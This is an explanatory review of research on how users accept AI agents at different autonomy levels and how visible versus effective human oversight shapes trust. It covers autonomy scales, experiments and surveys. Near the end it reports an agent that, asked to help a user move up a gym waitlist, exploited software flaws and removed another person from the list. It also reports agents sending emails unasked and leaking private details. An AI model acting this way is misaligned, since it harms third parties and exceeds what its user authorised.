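# User acceptance of AI agent autonomy levels and the role of visible human oversight

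## What autonomy levels, acceptance and oversight mean

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions for its user, such as opening web pages, running code, filling in forms and sending messages. Its autonomy level is how much it may do without a human deciding or approving. Designers fix part of this in advance, and users can often change the rest in the settings. Driverless vehicles also have autonomy levels. People accept some levels more readily than others. Researchers have tried to find out why, and in particular how much it matters to people that a human is watching over the system.

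Suppose a user wants to decline a meeting by email. An agent with very little autonomy lists a few possible replies and leaves the writing and sending to the user. With somewhat more autonomy, it drafts one reply and sends it once the user clicks "approve". With more still, it announces that the reply will go out in five minutes unless the user stops it. Beyond that, it sends the reply and reports afterwards, or reports only if the user asks. At the highest level, it reads the invitation, concludes that the user would rather not go, and declines without ever telling her. The model, the mailbox and the wording of the email can be the same in every version, but the versions differ in whether and when the user gets a say.

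### Where graded levels come from

Those versions roughly follow a ten-step scale that began with undersea machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles fitted with mechanical arms and sensors. Human divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do varied undersea work alone. The practical course was to add some computer help to a remotely controlled machine and keep a person in charge of the planning. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the computer runs the machine for short stretches under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally steers it directly or reprograms it.

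Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that he and Verplank wanted the levels to counter the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or it wasn't. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replies that the 1978 report was never meant to. So a level's position on the scale, high or low, is not a recommendation.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later gave designers a basis for deciding which system functions to automate, and how far. It distinguished four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it) and gave each its own level of automation.

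The email agent shows why a single number can't adequately describe a whole system's autonomy. One agent might read every message in the inbox unasked, rank them all by urgency and draft the replies, but need the user to click before it sends anything. Another might see only the message its user pastes in, then answer it on its own. The two could have the same average level across the four functions, even though the first has read all the user's mail and the second could send a colleague an embarrassing reply without her checking it. Parasuraman and his co-authors gave a further reason for care, which is that automation changes the work people do as well as reducing it. Someone who used to write letters may now check drafts instead, and her new job depends on which function the machine took over.

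Cars have their own scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its six levels divide the work of driving between the driver and the system. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, while the driver watches the road and steps in when needed. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over within the conditions its makers designed it for, such as a fixed area or fair weather. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

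A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can have a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 system for traffic jams. The manufacturer determines the level, and the human's role follows from the design and instructions, whatever the human then does. According to SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Nobody can therefore work out a feature's level by watching people use it, because the level describes who is supposed to be in charge.

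SAE International intended its levels as descriptions, not rules, but governments have since based rules on them. In August 2026, China released a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, to take effect on July 1, 2027. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, these systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The September 2024 version was only a recommendation.

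### Five roles for the user of an agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the most explicit scale of this kind for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define each level by the role it leaves to the user. To isolate the effect of the level, they keep the model, the tools (web browsing, code execution and document writing) and the request the same. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out.

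| Level | User's role | How the work gets done | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches; the agent suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code | The user decides every step, and the agent acts only when called on |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any time |
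| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user about direction and sources | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or reaches an action that needs consent | The user supplies a password, or approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone and finds its own way round obstacles | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

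Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks the user questions at both, but the user's answer can change more at level 3. Before writing up its findings, the level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. The level 4 agent chooses a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to approve it, offering other formats if the user refuses. In the email example, a consultant says what the reply should convey, while an approver gets a finished reply and a button. The button is an approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it.

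Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and rubber-stamp whatever appears. They also leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are important enough to ask about. This problem is greatest for risk-contingent autonomy, where the agent acts alone but asks the user when it detects a risk, because users have a say only if the agent notices the risk.

Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, while a much weaker one can run unattended on a small, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high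 autonomy. An agent with a browser, a mailbox and a credit card that keeps checking with its user has high agency and low autonomy. This distinction is useful for research on acceptance because someone who turns down an agent may object to how much it can do or to how seldom it asks, and researchers can't tell which if their study varies both together.

Feng and colleagues' proposed way to measure autonomy blurs the separation between autonomy and capability. The agent first tries a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a user helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. A clumsy agent would therefore get a lower level than a skilled one even if developers built both to run alone, so the level partly reflects capability. Developers can still set autonomy separately from capability,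 since they can make a strong agent stop and ask, but the level they choose may differ from the level this test assigns.

They also argue that a level 4 agent that can earn money once a user gives a simple approval carries similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn money entirely by itself. If so, an approval step adds safety only to the extent that the user would sometimes refuse.

### Acceptance, trust and reliance

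Acceptance is people's willingness to use a system or be subject to it, whether they state it in a survey or show it in what they do. Trust is their expectation that a system, or the person overseeing it, will serve their goals when they cannot check. Reliance is acting on a system's output or letting the system act, regardless of how they feel about it.

Much of the research treats attitudes, intentions and behaviour as links in a chain. In *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed work on trust between people, in automation and in AI. They report that automation researchers generally regard trust as an attitude, and theories of technology acceptance hold that attitudes shape intentions, which shape behaviour. If this always held, a researcher could measure any one of the three and infer the others.

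People can rely on a machine without trusting it. For example, a woman rides a driverless shuttle from the station to a hospital because no other bus goes there. She expects it to brake too late, so she sits near the door and holds the rail. She relies on the shuttle about as much as anyone can rely on a machine, but she does not trust it. Whether she accepts it depends on the measure. An operator counting passengers would say she does, but she would probably answer no to a questionnaire asking whether she is happy to travel without a driver. Office workers whose employer requires them to use an agent are in much the same position.

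A user can also trust an agent without relying on it for every step. She may be quite sure that it writes good emails and still insist on sending them herself, because she wants to keep her perceived control, the sense of being able to steer or stop the system.

More reliance on automation is not always better. Li and colleagues describe two ways it can go wrong. In misuse, people rely on automation too heavily and overlook information that contradicts it, even when that information is correct. In disuse, they refuse automation, sometimes out of a general suspicion of algorithms, and lose its benefits. Their ideal is trust that matches the technology's actual level of development. Evidence that people accept an arrangement more readily therefore doesn't show that the arrangement is good.

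### Three kinds of overseer

"Human oversight" can come from people in very different positions. The person closest to the agent is its user, who watches or approves what it does. If it writes an email for her, she knows what the email should achieve, and she suffers if it goes wrong. But she may not know whether a coding agent's next command will delete something she needs.

A professional reviewer checks a system's output as part of a job, usually on behalf of someone else. For example, a doctor may read an AI system's finding before the patient hears of it, or a loan officer may have the power to overturn a score. The reviewer has expertise that the patient or borrower lacks. The people affected seldom see the check, so they rely on their belief that someone competent has done it, which is called perceived oversight adequacy.

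A remote supervisor monitors or assists an autonomous system from another place. The term is looser than those in SAE International's taxonomy, which reserves "supervise" for a driver using a Level 1 or Level 2 feature and distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant gives information or advice when a vehicle meets a situation it can't manage. For instance, if the vehicle stops for an object in its lane, the assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle still does all the driving. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time, which SAE International doesn't count as driving automation.

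Remote assistance is becoming an occupation with its own training. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme, published voluntary guidance on preparing people for it. AVSC (2026) recommends baseline topics, a qualification process, refresher and remedial training, and attention to screen design and operator well-being. Concern about such jobs long predates driverless cars. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. A professional who reviews hundreds of mostly correct outputs a day is busier, but may have just as little to correct.

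For all three overseers, it helps to distinguish visible oversight from effective oversight. Oversight is visible when something signals that a human is in charge, such as an attendant on board, a label that promises human review, or an approval prompt. It is effective when the human detects errors and has the authority, time and means to correct them. A remote assistant might be effective even if no passenger has heard of them. An attendant with no way to stop the shuttle would be visible but not effective.

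### How researchers measure acceptance

Much of what we can conclude about acceptance depends on how researchers measured it. In a vignette survey, people read a short description of a system and say how willing they would be to use it. Half might read about an agent that asks before sending each email, and the other half about one that sends emails unprompted. If researchers assign the versions at random and change nothing else, the autonomy level explains any difference in the average answers beyond what chance would produce. Vignettes can also describe systems that don't exist yet. However, respondents face no consequences for their answers, and those who have never used an agent have to guess how they would feel and may give the answer that sounds sensible.

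Laboratory tasks give participants a stake in the outcome. Participants might sort an inbox with an agent's help, for pay that depends on the result, while researchers record when they delegate, check or overrule. Economic games do the same. Li and colleagues, writing about research on trust between people, note that such games involve real decisions and so reduce the pull towards socially pleasing answers. Some researchers also take physiological measurements. A fall in skin conductance, a sign of lower arousal, tends to go with greater trust in automation. One method uses skin response, heart rate and eye movements to estimate a driver's trust from moment to moment, whereas a questionnaire captures it only when the driver answers.

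Behavioural measures may capture reliance without trust, though. Li and colleagues list following a system's advice, delegating to it and checking it less as signs of trust. All of these are forms of reliance, so by that standard the woman on the hospital shuttle trusts it because she rides it. Laboratory sessions are also short and use artificial material, such as a made-up inbox instead of the participant's own. Field studies of shuttles avoid the artificial setting by questioning people who have just taken a real ride, but their respondents are mainly people who were willing to board.

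Usage logs record which autonomy settings people choose for their own work, how often they approve the agent's actions and when they interrupt it, sometimes over months. In a list of research needs published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan called for this kind of monitoring to compare what people do all day with what they say they do. Logs can show a user growing more permissive with experience, which a single survey cannot, but they don't show why. A user who switches off approval prompts may have come to trust the agent, grown tired of clicking or moved on to work where mistakes matter less. Users also choose their own settings, so those who choose high autonomy may differ from the rest in skill or in the tasks they bring. A log of active users also leaves out people who tried the agent once and quit after it made a mistake, such as sending the wrong email.

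## How acceptance changes with an agent's level of autonomy

Each step up in autonomy takes a decision away from the user, so it seems natural that acceptance would fall with each step. If so, people would like an agent best when it only advises, a little less when it asks before acting, and least when it acts unprompted. A study needs to compare at least three levels to show whether acceptance keeps falling, levels off or starts to rise.

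Much of the research compares two levels of autonomy. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who reviewed research on trust.) Each result is the difference, in standard deviations, between people's acceptance of an AI system and their acceptance of a human doing the same job. On average, people accepted the AI slightly less (−0.15), and the gap is smaller in newer publications. After adjustment for other features of the system, the task and the participants, systems that carried out a task themselves scored 0.335 lower than systems that only gave advice. At that difference, a randomly chosen score for an advisory system would be higher than one for a system that carried out the task about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

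That supports the assumption less directly than it seems to, because the human in each comparison was also advising or acting. If people dislike handing decisions over to anyone, that dislike lowers the scores of both human and machine and largely cancels out, so the −0.335 reflects extra reluctance towards machines that act. The comparison is also between studies that may differ in ways the adjustment missed, and 280 of the 287 results come from hypothetical scenarios.

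Li, Lai and Wang also recorded how much users took part while the system worked, for example by giving feedback or adjusting its operation. More involvement made no detectable difference to acceptance (0.048, with a standard error of 0.091), which fits badly with the assumption that people simply want as much say as possible. The researchers had expected involvement to lower acceptance when the AI is a tool, because taking part is a chore, and to raise it when the AI is more like an agent, because taking part gives users control. The two effects may have cancelled out.

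### An agent that asks only about risks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three levels of autonomy in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. They recruited 450 people in the United States through an online research platform to watch an agent run by a large language model (LLM) at work. Each participant supplied real details about their life, including three things they wanted to keep from the people in the scenario, such as a therapy appointment or credit-card debt.

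The agent then wrote five messages on the participant's behalf in a group chat, which was either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a discussion of a family trip with an aunt and a cousin. AI models played the other two people and mostly followed a script. Some of their questions, such as whether the participant was free tomorrow, could lead the agent to say too much.

At the lowest autonomy level, which Zhang and colleagues call "no autonomy", the agent still drafted each message, but the participant approved or edited it before it was sent. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this participant would be an approver. Under risk-contingent autonomy, the agent sent messages by itself unless a separate AI detector found sensitive information in a draft, which the participant then had to approve or edit. Under full autonomy, the agent sent every message and the participant could only watch, without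 the off-switch that Feng and colleagues give their observer.

The researchers also varied whether the agent had all the participant's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none. Combining the three autonomy levels with these three levels of access made nine groups of 50 participants. The detector's warnings worked the same way at every autonomy level, so participants who approved everything saw them too.

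Afterwards, participants rated their trust, privacy concern and willingness to use the agent again on seven-point scales. The table shows how the ratings differed from those of people who approved every message. The differences are sums of coefficients from Zhang and colleagues' statistical model.

| Information the agent had | Autonomy level | Trust | Privacy concern | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
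| All | Risk-contingent | +0.49 | −0.79 | +0.67 |
| All | Full | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Non-sensitive only | Risk-contingent | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.38 |
| Non-sensitive only | Full | −0.02 | −0.36 | −0.09 |
| None | Risk-contingent | −0.10 | +1.03 | −0.02 |
| None | Full | −0.32 | +0.63 | −0.40 |

When the agent had all their information, people trusted it more and worried less if it asked only about risks than if it asked about everything. Both differences were statistically significant. Willingness was also higher, but not significantly. Full autonomy did not differ significantly from approving every message in trust, worry or willingness. On this evidence, acceptance doesn't fall steadily as autonomy increases, because the middle level, where the agent asked only about risks, did best.

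With groups of 50, a moderate loss of trust under full autonomy could easily have gone undetected. The plausible effect on trust ranges from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about a third of a point, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that full autonomy and constant approval are equally acceptable.

The lower rows of the table also limit the finding. When the agent had no personal information, the advantage of risk-contingent autonomy disappeared, and privacy concern was about a point higher than among people who approved everything. A simple explanation is that users in these risk-contingent groups got something very close to full autonomy. The agent had no personal information to leak, and the detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, so the agent would hardly ever have stopped to ask. (Zhang and colleagues also state that everyone in the risk-contingent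 groups received at least one correct warning, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.) People probably liked seeing the agent stop when it was about to reveal something, and a promise to stop if necessary may not have the same effect.

### Why approving everything felt like less control

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to perceived control. They asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, their agreement with statements such as that they controlled what personal information the agent disclosed. This measure is narrower than a general sense of being able to steer or stop the agent.

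The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case perceived control. Compared with approving every message, risk-contingent autonomy raised perceived control by 0.48 points. Each extra point of perceived control was associated with 0.42 points more trust, 0.44 more willingness and 0.48 less privacy concern. Multiplying the two steps gives the part of the effect that runs through control, which is about 0.20 points more trust (0.48 × 0.42), 0.21 more willingness and 0.23 less privacy concern. All three were significant, but only narrowly. The researchers also tested whether the effect ran through how useful the agent seemed or through whether people thought it had revealed something sensitive, and neither route was significant.

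The same analysis helps explain why access to personal data reduced trust less under risk-contingent autonomy. Among people who approved everything, those whose agent had all their information felt 0.67 points less in control than those whose agent had none, and this lowered their trust. When the agent asked for approval selectively, this indirect effect on trust was much weaker and no longer significant.

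Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk-contingent autonomy works exclusively through perceived control, but their results don't support so strong a claim. Control accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gain in trust and less than a third of the fall in concern. When they reanalysed the data without participants who had experienced a detector error, none of the three routes explained a large part of the fall in concern. The link between perceived control and trust is also only a correlation. Participants rated both in the same questionnaire, and people who already trusted the agent may have rated it higher on control.

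Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with more actual control felt they had less because constant approval tires them and shifts responsibility onto them, whereas a selective request comes when a decision is needed. Tiredness seems an unlikely cause after five messages, although it could matter for someone who approves a coding agent's actions all day. It also fits poorly with another of their results. When the agent had no sensitive information to reveal, 86% of those who approved every message felt in control, the highest share in the experiment, even though they had just as many messages to approve.

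A more likely cause is the content of the drafts. Suppose a woman has told the agent that she doesn't want her colleagues to know about her therapist. If the agent submits every message for her approval and one draft mentions the appointment, she can delete the sentence, but she has learned that the agent will put her secrets in a message unless she stops it. If the agent has been sending messages on its own and then holds this one back, she sees a safeguard working. The second agent seems to be protecting her, even though the draft and the warning may be identical. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits both the 86% and the lack of any benefit where there was nothing to hold back.

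### What the participants caught

Feeling in control is less valuable if the agent still leaks private information. Every participant whose agent had full access faced at least one leak of something they had marked as private, with an average of 2.4 leaks. When asked afterwards whether the agent's messages had contained anything sensitive, 62% of those who had approved every message said yes, compared with 68% under risk-contingent autonomy and 58% under full autonomy. Overall, more than a third missed leaks of private information they had typed in a few minutes earlier.

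The 68% is weak evidence that selective requests make people better at spotting leaks, although Zhang and colleagues present it as support for that claim. Each group had 50 people, so the three percentages represent 31, 34 and 29 people. A gap of three people could easily be due to chance, and the researchers' own mediation model showed no significant difference between approving everything and being asked selectively.

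The results for acting on leaks were even less favourable to risk-contingent autonomy. Among participants who noticed a leak, 28 of 34 in the risk-contingent group removed at least one sensitive item, compared with 30 of 31 in the group that approved every action. These were 56% and 60% of each whole group. Although risk-contingent autonomy felt safer, it did not make oversight more effective by this measure. Some people in the risk-contingent group may have noticed a leak only after the agent had sent it.

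Risk-contingent autonomy also depends on the detector, which caught 316 leaking messages and missed 61. A miss matters most when the agent sends by default, because someone who approves every message might still catch the leak. In the risk-contingent group with full access, 21 of the 50 participants had at least one leak sent without being asked for approval. Across all autonomy levels, participants who experienced a miss trusted the agent 0.58 points less than those who didn't.

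A better detector would help, but catching more leaks can mean asking users more often. When the researchers reran the test with newer models, GPT-5.5 missed 7 leaks but raised 106 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed 19 and raised 27. The experiment doesn't show how many needless requests people would tolerate before the agent felt like one that asks about everything.

The other limits mostly concern realism. No real colleague or aunt received the leaked information, each participant used the agent once for a few minutes, and both settings were everyday conversations. The number of leaks varied between participants because the agent wrote its own messages. The researchers also replaced 11 participants for whom the detector had missed leaks and given no correct warnings, so the results describe a safeguard that works at least some of the time.

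### Acting with and without an explanation

Autonomy and opacity often occur together, since an agent that acts alone may also explain less. An eye-tracking experiment, *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), varied the two separately. In a mock online shop, 72 people completed three short tasks with a chat assistant. In some tasks, the assistant only recommended a product and the participant did the clicking. In others, it put the product in the basket, applied any coupon and chose the delivery option, and the participant could undo or change what it had done. Half the participants were told only what the assistant was doing, while the others also got a preview of its actions and a short reason.

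With bare statements, the results matched the common assumption. When the assistant acted instead of recommending, trust fell by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, perceived control fell by 0.61, and unease rose by 0.75. The roughly three-minute tasks took about 26 seconds less, but the odds that a participant would reverse one of the assistant's choices tripled.

The preview and reason changed this considerably. With them, people trusted the acting assistant about 0.6 points more than the recommending one and felt about equally in control with both, based on adding the interaction effect to the basic one. Much of the apparent dislike of autonomy may therefore be dislike of not knowing what is about to happen. The eye-tracking data fit this reading, since people given the explanations spent more time looking at the chat and checked the result about a third of a second sooner after the assistant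 acted.

Unease followed a different pattern. The explanations lowered it overall, but having the assistant act still added about as much unease as before. People could understand what the assistant was doing, trust it, and still feel uncomfortable that it was acting for them. They also reversed its choices about as often as before, although in some cases they may simply have changed their minds.

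The paper's exact numbers need caution because it reports an average transparency rating of 5.18 on a scale that ends at 5, which must be an error in the calculation or the write-up. The online shopping tasks also carried very little risk, since they involved no payment and had an undo button.

### When being asked gets in the way

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) reports a Darmstadt experiment in which the lower levels of autonomy did worst. Fifty people played a computer game in which they and a robot sorted deliveries in an office under time pressure. Only the human could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch their labels, so neither could finish alone.

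Ten participants played with each of five versions of the robot. One version waited for commands, one asked what to do when a problem arose, one suggested an action and waited for confirmation, and one acted and then reported. The fifth adapted its autonomy to the situation, bringing a label when it was confident which colour the human needed and asking when it was unsure. The human could still give the robot orders in every version.

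Participants with the two least autonomous robots wanted them to take more initiative. They answered only 27% of the questions from the robot that asked what to do, often missing the others because they were busy. Those whose robot waited for confirmation wished it would sort the books or answer the door without waiting. Participants whose robot acted first complained mainly about accuracy, because it sometimes brought the wrong label. Hardly anyone liked being told to change what they themselves were doing.

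Users rated the adaptive robot the most intelligent, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 2.1 to 2.6 for the others, but only its lead over the robot that waited for commands was statistically significant. The adaptive robot's teams also had the highest average score, 220 points against 197 to 211. The researchers describe this as the best performance, but none of the differences in score were significant, and with ten people per version, only large differences would have been. Users rated the adaptive robot less helpful (4.3) than the robot that suggested and waited (4.5) and the one that acted first (4.4).

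Both the adaptive robot and Zhang and colleagues' risk-contingent agent act by default and ask when something might go wrong. The robot asked when it was unsure what its partner needed, while the chat agent asked when its message might do harm. These triggers differ because an agent could be sure of its facts and still send a harmful message, such as one telling the aunt about the credit-card debt.

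The Darmstadt researchers also describe an earlier field study by Alan and colleagues (2014) that let people choose how much autonomy an agent had in switching their electricity tariff. Half raised it to a semi-autonomous setting, the rest left it at the lowest, and nobody chose full autonomy. People may still want to make the final decision when it affects their electricity bill, even if they find constant questions annoying in a game.

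### Control weighed against results

Users might readily give up control if the results were good enough. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested this in *Beyond algorithm aversion* with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Participants chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each either gave the participant the final say or acted automatically, and each offered either better or worse results. The abstract gives 841 participants, but the three samples described in the paper add up to 631.

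In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, with expected returns of 3% or 21%. The algorithm's expected return explained 26% of the variation in their preferences, and the expert's explained 20%. Whether participants would have the final say explained only 1% with the algorithm and 2% with the expert. In the second experiment, participants invested a real pound supplied by the researchers, and having the final say no longer had a significant effect.

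In the third experiment, on choosing a romantic date, the order reversed and control mattered more than accuracy. Control explained 15% of the variation when an algorithm made the choice and 13% when an expert did, while the accuracy of the match (75% or 95%) explained 10% and 8%. Schaap and colleagues suggest this is because investing has a clear measure of success, whereas a good match is harder to define and touches on a person's identity.

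The ranges they chose may also have contributed. A return of 21% is seven times a return of 3%, while 95% accuracy is only about 27% higher than 75%. If the investment options had been 9% and 11%, control might have mattered more. Participants in the second experiment also stood to lose only a pound they had just been given, so it doesn't show that people would give up control over their savings.

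In all three experiments, control mattered about as much with the human expert as with the algorithm. This suggests that some of the reluctance to let an AI system act is reluctance to let anyone else act. Li, Lai and Wang's comparison with humans largely removes the effect of this general reluctance.

### Why the results disagree

The experimental results conflict most on the effect of users losing the final say. In the mock shop, this lowered trust unless the assistant explained itself. In the group chat, it made no significant difference, and in the office game, people often welcomed it. In the conjoint experiments, the importance of having the final say ranged from negligible to greater than that of accuracy.

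The conflict may be partly statistical. The loss of trust in the shop, converted to a seven-point scale, is about half a point, which is at the very edge of the range consistent with Zhang and colleagues' data for full autonomy. Their comparison was also unusual because the agent that asked for approval kept drafting messages containing secrets. When the agent had no personal information, the estimates for full autonomy were in the same direction as those from the shop, with lower trust, more concern and less willingness, although Zhang and colleagues did not test those differences separately.

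Differences between the tasks probably explain the rest. In the office game, each question interrupted timed work and a wrong label lost the player a few seconds, so asking was often worse than making a mistake. In the chat, answering was easy and nobody could take back a secret once the agent had sent it. The shop fell in between, since mistakes were reversible but checking took little effort. *Assistant or Actor?*, a 2026 study of 20 students, also compared tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. The students tried an agent that could send emails and run commands.

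The studies also measured different things. The Darmstadt participants rated helpfulness and intelligence, and a robot can earn good ratings on both by getting on with the work. Zhang and colleagues asked about trust and privacy, where one bad message can outweigh four good ones. Li, Lai and Wang found an overall preference for advice by averaging over such different situations, but they estimate that about 93% of the variation among their results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. There could well be tasks in which people would rather the system acted, even though the average is negative.

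A survey about automated cars suggests that the same person, with much the same trust in a system, can want quite different levels of autonomy from it in different situations. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, showed 206 drivers two imagined journeys, one on a busy highway where another car cuts in, the other on a quiet street where the car slows down for a school that is not yet visible. At each stage, participants chose what they would do, from checking their phone to taking the wheel, and the researchers converted the answers into autonomy levels. Participants' trust in the car on one journey correlated with their trust on the other (0.58), but the levels of autonomy they allowed on the two journeys were not correlated. The analysis is preliminary, and nobody was in a moving car.

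## Which actions people want to approve themselves

A user may let an agent search her whole inbox but refuse to let it send even one message. She can redo a bad search without anyone else knowing, but the recipient of a bad email may read it before she does.

*Assistant or Actor?* reports that an experiment at Virginia Tech found this difference within single sessions. Twenty computer science undergraduates tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, browse the web, run commands and send messages. All had used chatbots, but none had used an agent with such a range of actions. Each did the same five tasks, with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent on five-point scales after each task. The last column of the table shows how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

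| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

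Participants wanted to approve the agent's actions significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted the agent least with the email, and the difference was significant for every task except the schedule. They did not report a significantly greater need to supervise the agent or verify its work on the email, although a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate difference. They seem to have wanted the chance to approve or reject the email before it was sent, more than closer supervision throughout.

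Stakes alone don't explain which actions participants wanted to approve. The assignment check produced the weakest wish for approval, although handing in the wrong file could lose a student marks. After the email task, all 20 participants complained that the agent had sent the message without asking. The researchers think the email differed because another person received it and nobody could unsend it. In the assignment check, the agent only named a file, which the student could open before handing it in, and participants said they would double-check it themselves.

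The researchers classed both tasks as irreversible. They counted the assignment check because a student can't take back a submitted assignment, but the agent only gave advice and never submitted anything. The agent did act in the email task, which makes the two tasks harder to compare. The result may partly reflect the general preference for advice over action that Li, Lai and Wang found across many studies.

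### Regret without a mistake

The researchers use "delegation regret" to mean a user's regret that an agent did something she would not have authorised, even if it did it well. A better model would fix errors such as a clumsily written email, but a user who regrets that the agent sent the email at all needs it to show her the draft before sending.

One participant thought the agent had done a good job but still called it risky to let it send the email unchecked. Another had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but expected it to stop first in case there was something to add or leave out. This participant gave the instruction before there was any text to read, so it did not quite amount to approval of the finished email.

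After the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 participants expressed milder surprise that the agent had saved a file in their folder. They could easily delete the file, so irreversibility doesn't explain their reaction. One participant complained that the agent hadn't mentioned saving it.

A user can also approve a goal but object to how the agent reaches it. The Indian Express describes an Australian man who asked an OpenClaw agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed someone ahead of him from the list. An approval prompt that covered only the booking would not have shown him these steps.

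The evidence for delegation regret is limited. The researchers inferred it from written comments and didn't ask participants to rate it. They also asked participants to name the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which invites complaints. The email received the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may have come from ordinary disappointment with the result.

### What 20 students and five tasks leave open

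This experiment can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of external visibility, because the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else. Participants did not permanently delete a private file, which would be irreversible but unseen by others, or share a document with a colleague and then withdraw access, which would be visible but partly reversible. An email to a professor is also socially delicate, and a student might care less about approving a message to a friend. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't isolate the cause of the email result, and that high stakes alone were not enough to produce it.

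Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email always came second, when the agent's behaviour was still new to them. This version of OpenClaw also sent emails without showing a draft first. The 4.65 rating is probably partly a reaction to having just seen that happen, and people who had been shown a draft might have answered differently.

The researchers expect less technical people to be more cautious than the students they studied, in which case the results would understate the public's caution. That is plausible but untested, and people who know less about agents may instead be less cautious because they are less aware of what could go wrong. Twenty students from one university can't show what share of the public would want to approve an email or a purchase.

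### How surveys get from 8% to 69%

Surveys can reach the wider public, but their results look contradictory. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* describes a survey of 2,000 British adults by the polling company Censuswide, with results published in October 2026. In that survey, 34% would not be comfortable with any AI control, 27% preferred the AI to prepare things and wait for approval, and 23% would let it do routine tasks alone if it asked about important ones. However, Croud (2026), a marketing agency, reported that 69% of Americans were open to AI buying things for them without their approval.

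Nationality explains only some of this gap, because Croud also surveyed the UK and got 56%. If 34% of Britons refuse all AI control and another 27% want to approve everything, at most 39% would let an agent buy something without approval. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the questions or the samples.

Poll results differ even more within the United States. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 322 consumers about letting AI make purchase decisions. *What Your Customers Really Think About AI Agency*, from the customer-service software company Avaya, reports a survey of 558 adults on which actions they would authorise in advance. Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Commerce Report* (2026) covers a poll by the payments company Adyen. The largest and most careful of these surveys is Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026),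 for which the research organisation NORC questioned 4,073 adults from a randomly selected panel.

| What Americans would let an AI system do | Share willing or comfortable | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without approval in at least one of ten categories | 69% | Croud |
| Handle all the shopping, including the final purchase, once preferences are set | 51% | Adyen |
| Buy household essentials without approval | 26% | Croud |
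| Buy routine products when they run low, without approval each time | About 24% | Consumer Reports |
| Make the purchase decision in lower-stakes categories | At most 11% | Gartner |
| Buy within a spending limit the customer has set | 8% | Avaya |

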